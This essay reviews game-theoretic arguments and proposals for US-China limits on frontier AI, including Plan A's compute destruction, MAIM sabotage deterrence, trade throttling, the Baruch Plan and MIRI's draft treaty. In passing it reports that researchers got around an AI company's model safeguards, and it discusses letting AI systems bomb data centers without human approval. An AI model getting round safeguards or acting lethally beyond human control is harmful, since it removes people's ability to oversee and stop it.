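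The formulas also show how confident a country has to be that its rival will keep to the limit. The required probability is the gain from accelerating divided by h, which is 67 percent when h = 3. To lower it to the one-in-nine figure in *The Manhattan Trap*, h would have to be 18, almost twice what the winner receives.

Some of the model's assumptions make restraint look more attractive than it might be under a treaty. At the baseline pace, the countries still develop AGI, with no risk of catastrophe, and each has an even chance of being first. A treaty that stopped development would postpone those benefits or give them up. In the model, the harm is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer added a great deal of danger, a state might prefer to wait even after its rival had cheated, and its threat to resume racing would no longer be credible. The same problem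 arises in Gan's model when the danger is extreme.

In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation can then survive even if the first-mover advantage outweighs the harm, provided that keeping to the baseline earns higher returns from ordinary AI than accelerating alone. With h = 1, accelerating alone yields 1 more than restraint when AGI arrives. To offset this, restraint has to earn at least 0.11 more per round if the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50 percent. This is hard to achieve if the developer with the newest model attracts the most customers.

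The condition for cooperation is weaker if states threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation can then hold if states do better in the meantime under joint restraint than in a joint race. In both cases, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is too dangerous to build, but these models assume that governments would recognize superintelligence or AGI in advance. Climate policy poses a similar problem, because countries may trigger a catastrophe if they go past a threshold in the climate system. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports laboratory games in which groups could usually cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they knew where the threshold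 was. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own, then chose once how many chips to buy. They could not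 punish one another.

The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from a range centered on 150. Every group would have done best by buying enough chips to reach the top of its range. But a player who buys one more of the expensive chips gives up €1, gets €0.05 back, and reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. The last chip is worth its net price of €0.95 only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95). The theory therefore predicted that groups could cooperate in the two narrowest versions and would fail in the other three.

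| Threshold in chips | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Once the range extended 7 percent to either side of 150, every group failed.

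*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a later experiment on whether a warning partway through a game could restore cooperation. In it, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of them contributed enough. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 percent reached $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was within 30 percent of $120, and 40 percent of these groups reached $120. With a warning accurate to within 10 percent, 70 percent did. Each version had only ten groups, so the improvement from 30 to 70 percent was not statistically significant, although the increase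 in contributions was. Even with the more accurate warning, only 20 percent of groups contributed the $132 needed to be certain of avoiding the loss.

If AI is similar, a government deciding whether to permit one more training run will see a definite benefit and a small increase in a risk that nobody can measure. Its rival will see the same, and the two may pass the threshold in steps that each looked reasonable. Nobody can place the dangerous level of AI capability within 10 percent, and it is unclear what scale would be used to measure it. The early warning signs that Wagman wants the two countries to agree on would have to be quite precise to change this.

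The laboratory result does not carry over directly to AI, mainly because it depends on the size of the loss. The players stood to lose about half of their €31. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the theory would predict cooperation with a range of uncertainty of up to about 1,580 chips, so a government that expects human extinction might hold back despite great uncertainty. But AI may offer a large prize to a state that goes ahead alone and survives, and the experiments offered no such prize. The players also knew that a threshold existed and exactly how much they would lose by missing it. Governments dispute both points. The players were anonymous students in groups of six or ten, with no inspectors and no history of dealing with one another. Two governments might find it easier to build trust, although the number of players does not enter the formula for the 15.8-chip limit.

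Governments could avoid the problem of an unknown threshold by agreeing on a definite limit well short of any plausible danger, such as a cap on compute. But going slightly over the cap would probably do no harm, so fear of catastrophe would not deter violations, and the other parties would have to penalize them. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly argued that when the threshold for climate catastrophe is very uncertain, countries need enforcement like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

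### Signing in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, reject the idea that the United States and China see the danger in the same way. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would make US companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. China is also behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it benefits from anything that slows the leader. In terms of the payoffs, China's T is higher than its C, while American law prevents the United States from obtaining T at all. A treaty cannot survive on mutual reassurance if even one party's T is higher than its C.

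They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They also consider verification close to impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. According to a note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise and to develop AI as fast as possible.

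The best reply to these precedents is that cheating on an AI limit would endanger the cheater. German rearmament threatened Germany's neighbors, but a secret superintelligence project could destroy the state that ran it, even if every other state complied. This difference weakens the precedents but doesn't make them irrelevant, because a government can want a weapon that it knows endangers its own people. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret program, although a germ that escaped from a laboratory would have infected Soviet citizens first.

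Verification looks more feasible if the aim is to find very large training projects instead of inspecting what each model does. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling military AI in general is unlikely to work, because its uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and whistleblowers and auditors could add to the evidence. They concede that verification would become much harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

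Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on keeping track of chips, but they report serious gaps in current controls. Smugglers have allegedly disguised the destinations of servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organizations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. These gaps would be a problem for a treaty, since inspectors would have to account for undeclared hardware, but they are just as much a problem for a policy of denial. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so that case is not a failure of verification.

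China's weaker position does not prove bad faith. A country that is behind has an honest reason to want the leader to slow down, but also a reason to refuse a bad deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place. If China planned to sign and cheat, the terms would matter much less to it.

### What leaders believe

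The disagreement therefore depends on how likely leaders in Washington and Beijing think they would be to lose control of a system they built alone, and how much they think they would gain if they kept control. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs, and they note that different perceptions would change the game. Expectations about who is winning also matter. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it would let both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. A government confident of a large lead has less reason to want that balance.

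Some evidence suggests that leaders take the danger seriously. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, and the LessWrong post notes that Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that rolled back most of its work on AI governance in order to win, but kept some on cybersecurity and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But speeches and agendas are weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would also talk about shared danger.

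A government's response to a rival slowing down would be more informative, because it would willingly slow down too only in an assurance game. Trump has said he resists guardrails to preserve the American lead, which fits the prisoners' dilemma better. The best sign of an assurance game would be a government delaying its most capable system because it doubted it could control the system, when no treaty required the delay and no rival was about to catch up.

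The nearest American example falls well short of that. In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, apparently because researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. The company withdrew the models from public release. The government was willing to restrict one of its leading developers, but over misuse by outsiders. The order concerned access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train stronger ones.

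## The view that states can hold each other to a limit by retaliation

Other writers accept that a government may gain by cheating even when it understands the danger, so they want the parties themselves to lower T, the payoff from advancing alone, until a breach does the violator more harm than good. A state could respond to a breach by resuming its own development, sabotaging the violator's project or cutting off trade. Each response also hurts the state that retaliates, so a government thinking about cheating will ask whether its rival would accept that harm.

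### Plan A

A state that threatens to resume development if another breaches the limit only has to notice the breach in time and still have the chips and researchers to race. But carrying out the threat becomes more dangerous over time, and Plan A concludes that the threat would not be enough on its own.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance of anything like this happening.

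Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how verification works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, use sales records to trace existing ones outside the big data centers, and move nearly all chips into licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. The team expects to locate 98.5 percent of all chips and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

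AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models, with logs in real time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a developer could do as it liked for a month after each visit. Auditors might also mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research, which a rival company would be keen to point out.

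Under Plan A, companies keep training stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together, until the models match top human experts in the mid-2030s. The number of chips keeps growing throughout, partly because developers with plenty of compute can use safer methods that are less compute-efficient.

If the deal collapsed, however, both countries would resume the race with far more chips than they had when they signed. Tom Davidson calls this surplus "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033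 and less than a day in 2040. A country that threatens to resume development is therefore threatening to enter a much worse race than the one the treaty ended. If that race is dangerous enough, R falls below S and the threat stops being credible.

### What follows a breach of Plan A

Plan A's solution is to destroy the new data centers before the race resumes, which its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this. Chips could require regular codes from the rival country and stop working without them. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each country could reach the other's. If Chinese forces advanced on the American sites, the staff would presumably wreck the chips to keep China from taking them, which would eliminate the compute without a missile strike on Northern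 Virginia.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the choice of data center sites. If the data centers were farther from the rival, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, and the owner would be more likely to keep them. The rival might also decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble.

Kokotajlo assumes that a state whose data centers are destroyed will destroy the other side's in return. Each would then fall back on a "cold storage" reserve of chips, set by prior agreement to reflect the balance of power before the deal. The race could resume from roughly where it had stopped.

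All this is for grave breaches, such as an attempt to reach superintelligence ahead of everyone else. States settle smaller disputes through diplomacy. In the scenario's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" before Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. Kokotajlo mentions tariffs and extra controls as ways to apply pressure in such cases.

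*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that quotes this passage, objects that the plan offers no way to settle disputes except destruction. Under trade law, governments can at least argue their case before a panel. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy without a similar procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design, but that openness combined with the threat of destruction is already better than no deal.

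The critic's point about evidence is harder to answer. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal because radar can detect missiles in flight. Under Plan A, the signal would often be the opinion of experts who disagree. Publishing training logs solves the detection problem, but the two governments must still judge whether the logged training is a breach.

### The price of destroying compute

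Davidson doubts that the victim of a breach would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter the victim from punishing the breach. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying data centers would also achieve little if the cheat could quickly rebuild them, so Plan A would let the rival destroy chip factories and robots as well. Davidson reckons the punishment would in practice destroy most of the physical economy. He adds that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less.

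Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be. If destroying compute did little damage, governments would threaten it whenever they quarreled over tariffs. But the prospect of huge losses also protects a cheat whose breach is only moderately alarming. Suppose a government values everything it could lose at 100, values the data centers, factories and robots it would lose by retaliating at 30, and believes that destroying the cheat's compute would remove the danger. It should retaliate only if it thinks the breach has more than a 30 percent chance of leading to the loss of everything. As the economy depends more on AI, that threshold rises.

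Kokotajlo gives an example in which the threat fails. Some years into the deal, a new American president favors faster progress, and US companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and are unwilling to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He argues in defense of the deal that these governments would stand aside only if they thought the risk was modest, and that they would have had several years of slower progress in which to study it. This is a fair argument that Plan A is better than a race, but it also means that the deal would not hold against a government that could make its breach look safe.

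China's threat to retaliate is weaker than America's. Davidson notes that under the plan, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much once both fell back on their reserves. China would therefore lose much of its relative position by punishing an American breach. A state that cheated might also copy its trained models and new methods to a safe place before it lost its data centers. The critic of Plan A has the opposite worry, that China might destroy everyone's compute on purpose because its economy depends less on chips than America's does.

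Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but nobody could stop the destruction after a false alarm. He leans toward having the two countries ban new chips and chip factories instead, while letting software improve slowly. A state that broke such a deal would need time to build more compute, so the others would have less to destroy and longer to respond. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main objection is that an algorithm, unlike a data center, can't be destroyed once someone has invented it.

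Plan A starts with two countries but is meant to include every country that has a major AI program or controls part of the chip supply chain. It also needs countries to host the data centers, though Kokotajlo says others could replace Canada and Mongolia. A third AI power would be a bigger problem. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers within China's reach and some within America's, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone. Davidson points out that it would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and that China and Europe could break the deal together.

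The plan's designers do not expect it to be very stable. One estimates a 50 percent chance that such a deal would break down or weaken seriously within ten years. The co-author who explained the choice of sites puts the risk from a secret project at about 20 percent, and so considers open collapse the bigger danger.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might be able to deter a breakout without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google;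 and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to see a superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, because a promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure them. A developer that expected rivals to stop its project before it was finished would have less reason to start.

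Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A's compute destruction a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A, the two countries agree to make their new data centers easy to destroy, while MAIM relies on weaknesses that already exist. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

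A state can therefore take part in MAIM only if it has the means to strike and enough intelligence about its rivals to know when. Russia could threaten an American project without having a competitive one of its own, but a small country could do very little. Staying outside a treaty does not protect a developer from a strike. This removes one advantage of Barrett's free rider, although the states able to strike might each wait for another to take the risk.

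### How well sabotage deters

MAIM is more about prevention than revenge. A saboteur aims to keep its rival from succeeding, so it does not need to admit responsibility. This aim also limits the punishment. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as it would if a rival wrecked it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

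Gan's payoffs illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that one state advances while the other holds back, and that sabotage stops the project before it has added any danger. The violator has spent 0.8 on development instead of 0.2 on pausing, but is otherwise no worse off than under mutual restraint, so it ends up with 1.9 instead of 2.5. Because it would have gained 0.7 by succeeding and loses only 0.6 by failing, sabotage would deter it only if the chance of stopping the project were at least 54 percent. If the victim responded by racing instead, the violator would end up with 1.0, and a 32 percent chance of that response would be enough to deter it.

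The victim has more reason to carry out a threat of sabotage, though. It would get 1.0 by racing but could return to 2.5 by stopping the project. Suppose the attack is certain to work and its only drawback is the risk of a war that leaves the attacker with nothing. With these invented numbers, the victim would do better to attack if it put the risk of war below 60 percent. The threat is credible because a government might accept a high risk of war to carry it out.

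Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows it down. Rivals can also steer it toward safer methods by threatening to attack only the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that in practice no state would continue once it saw how strongly the others would respond.

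### Red lines, escalation and hidden projects

Several critics argue that MAIM cannot work because nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line. They propose "intelligence recursion" instead, meaning AI research that runs without human involvement, unlike today's AI-assisted research. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that if this left too little time to respond, states could agree on earlier red lines and inspect for them. The time to respond would shrink as chips accumulated and made a recursion faster.

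They also argue that a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a rival would have to infer a recursion inside a data center from stolen documents or changes in power use.

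Rehman and colleagues fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that MAIM would reduce it. They want states to discuss their red lines, agree on a ladder of escalating responses and open their projects to verification. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centers away from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people.

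Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named it, but a doctrine can change how often governments resort to it. They themselves expect international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is not reassuring, because Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States could.

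A developer could also try to hide its project or harden it against attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take much time and money in the near term and would put the developer at a disadvantage in the race. Rivals would also take heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent. This answer holds only while frontier AI depends on enormous data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a system that states can verify. They also see the threat of sabotage as a possible route to a treaty because, they say, rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without a strong means of detecting and stopping violations.

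The argument rests on the assumption that superintelligence would let one state overpower the rest. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state would gain less from a breakout, and its rivals would have less reason to risk a war over it. But a government could still attack if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to become unbeatable.

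### Throttling trade

Trade pressure can work earlier than sabotage or compute destruction, which are meant for a state that has begun a dangerous project. It can be used on a state that has not agreed to any restraint. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in October 2026, argue that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The obvious targets are imports that China's AI industry needs, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them. A broader threat could extend to Chinese exports.

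They think a threat is necessary because China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. If both countries slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the deal lasts.

The share of power China would insist on depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. In Gan's example, each country gets half of the strategic control in a race, and racing carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. China would then do better under a deal that left it only about 8 percent of the control. If China thought racing was no riskier than a pause, it would insist on a third. If throttling also lowered China's payoff by 0.5 for as long as it stayed outside the deal, the share it would accept would fall from a third to about a fifth. The threat of throttling can therefore make a somewhat unequal deal acceptable to China, but not one that leaves it with almost nothing.

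The American side also has difficulty with the terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, which Washington is likely to find unacceptable, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the companies that later endorsed pacing, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, since a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

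China can also respond in kind. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, it has reduced its dependence on the American market and withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets to put pressure on the United States. Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claim that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to prevent its partners from enforcing them. If so, a deal enforced only by trade penalties would be weakest against China, the country it was meant to restrain.

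A trade threat also works only if there is something left to withhold. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips and tightened the rules in November 2026, so it may now gain more by offering to relax the controls than by threatening to extend them. Such an offer would be a side payment. The threat would also be much weaker if suppliers in other countries kept selling, which is why the Montreal Protocol's trade ban committed all its members. Existing controls can also hinder a deal. Kokotajlo points out that verification requires the Chinese government to know where its own chips are, and smuggling makes that harder. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

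The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to an approach that involves no threat. Its *How to pace the US frontier* recommends slowing development within the United States first and moving to an international agreement when one becomes feasible. Kokotajlo argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the United States would risk less by holding back first than the value of S in Gan's example suggests.

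### Matching the penalty to the breach

| Retaliation | Whom it hurts | How fast it works | Can the target respond in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race after destroying new data centers (Plan A) | Both sides, and everyone else if the race ends in catastrophe | At once if the chip codes work; longer if troops have to seize the sites | Yes, by design |
| Sabotage (MAIM) | The developer first; both sides if the conflict spreads | Quickly, if the attacker has prepared | Yes, if the attacker has AI projects within reach |
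| Throttling trade | Companies and consumers in both countries | Months or years, since existing data centers keep running | Yes; China can withhold minerals and magnets |

Trade penalties are the easiest response to an ordinary breach, but they may work too slowly to stop a breakout. Destroying data centers could be fast enough, but governments would save it for an emergency. A state could exploit the gap between these two responses by advancing in small steps, none of them serious enough to make its rival wreck both economies.

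The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend is meant to cover such cases. A rival could begin with minor sabotage, such as a cyberattack that ruins one training run, and do more damage if the developer carried on. They say that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who was responsible, but they also want the rival to use these early attacks to warn the developer that it has crossed a line. This works only if the developer recognizes the attack as a rival's warning, and engineers who find a ruined training run may blame a software bug and start again.

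## The view that an outside enforcer is needed

To retaliate against a breach, a government must notice it, be sure of what it has seen and accept losses of its own. Any of these steps can fail, and some writers think limits on AI should not depend on them. They want a world authority, or a coalition of states, that commits in advance to stopping anyone who breaks the limits.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. By contrast, if a state gets away with cheating on a climate treaty, the damage is limited and the others can tighten the rules. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill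 everyone, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Over such a period, threats that nearly always work may not be enough. To use invented numbers, if each capable state had a 1 percent chance per year of building a superintelligence despite the halt, the chance of at least one succeeding within twenty years would be 33 percent with two such states and 87 percent with ten.

An outside enforcer would sometimes fail too, so this arithmetic is a reason to use one only if it would fail less often than rivals who threaten each other. It might, because the victim of a breach has to decide after the breach whether to respond and may let it pass, as governments do in Kokotajlo's example. An enforcer with a mandate would already have decided whether to respond, and it could spread the burden of acting over many states.

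The number of capable states may also grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a treaty that began by monitoring clusters of 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to monitor single chips after two and a half years. Two superpowers can watch each other closely, but a system of mutual threats among dozens of governments is much harder to maintain. Barrett found that punishing cheating by suspending restraint works only in groups that are small relative to the gains from cooperation.

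### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an enforcer of this kind for nuclear technology in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposal to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which took advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. The committee wanted an international authority to own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could do harmless work under license. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's plan relied on openness and cooperation and included no immediate punishment for violators.

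Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 14, 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan*, he asked for penalties fixed in advance and "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". They would cover five offenses, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a license. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked such a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

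He worried that the time to respond could run out while governments were still arguing about what to do. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. By his estimate, a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need 12 months or less.

The authority's monopoly was supposed to make cheating easy to recognize. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch also wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it would understand any misuse it found. The Spectator (1946) similarly wrote that month that inspectors alone "would not always know what to look for".

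Baruch did not explain who would carry out the penalties. His proposed authority would have had managers, scientists and inspectors, but he did not mention an army. Under the findings of the 1946 control talks, which appear in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members and the United Nations. States would have had to impose the penalties, and only the United States had atomic bombs.

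The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a rival plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones first. On July 24 he told a closed meeting that the Soviet Union would not accept Baruch's plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the authority would have stood outside the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and that a majority belonging to the United States would have made its decisions.

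The order of the steps also favored the United States. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. In terms of the payoff table, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept S for some years in return for a promise of C. The Soviet Union continued its project and tested a bomb in 1949. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), the UN Atomic Energy Commission was gone by 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

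A plan with fairer terms might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, because the two powers distrusted each other, their interests conflicted around the world, and the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

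One failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence about what the United States and China could agree on. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests. But companies develop most AI, whole economies already use it, and outsiders would find limits on it harder to verify. The negotiators in 1946 also knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, while governments may have to decide about AI before seeing a comparable demonstration of its dangers.

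### Limits backed by airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a different kind of enforcement, backed by military force, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he thought members should be willing to destroy it in an air strike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

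Yudkowsky was clearer than Baruch about who would carry out the punishment. He relied on states that already had air forces instead of a world authority. These states would also judge each case, using their own intelligence reports, and could target a country that had signed nothing. If a forbidden training run could kill everyone, risking nuclear war might be worthwhile, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But the government ordering the strike would have to be right about the danger of that particular computing cluster, and nobody else would check its reasoning.

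Other writers have kept Baruch's idea of an authority that does the dangerous work itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such proposals. One would reserve training runs above 10^24 operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium, and another would reserve those above 10^23 for a joint laboratory. A training run that large anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose, as an enrichment plant outside the authority would have been under Baruch's plan. Scholefield et al. would instead leave development with companies and let an international network of AI safety institutes order a pause when the risks were unacceptable. Most of these institutes belong to governments, so such an order would have little effect if a government refused to impose it on its own companies.

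### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the treaty's limit. Smaller runs need approval if they exceed 10^22 operations, clusters of more than 16 leading chips must be kept in monitored buildings, and members must stop research that would bring superintelligence closer.

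An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It sets policy, approves special inspections and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips and monitor their use. The technical body can tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's actions.

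Any treaty member can accuse another of a breach. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take the case to the council, which decides whether there was a violation. The council can then require more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The voting rules do not require an accused council member to recuse itself, so a finding against China would need China's vote.

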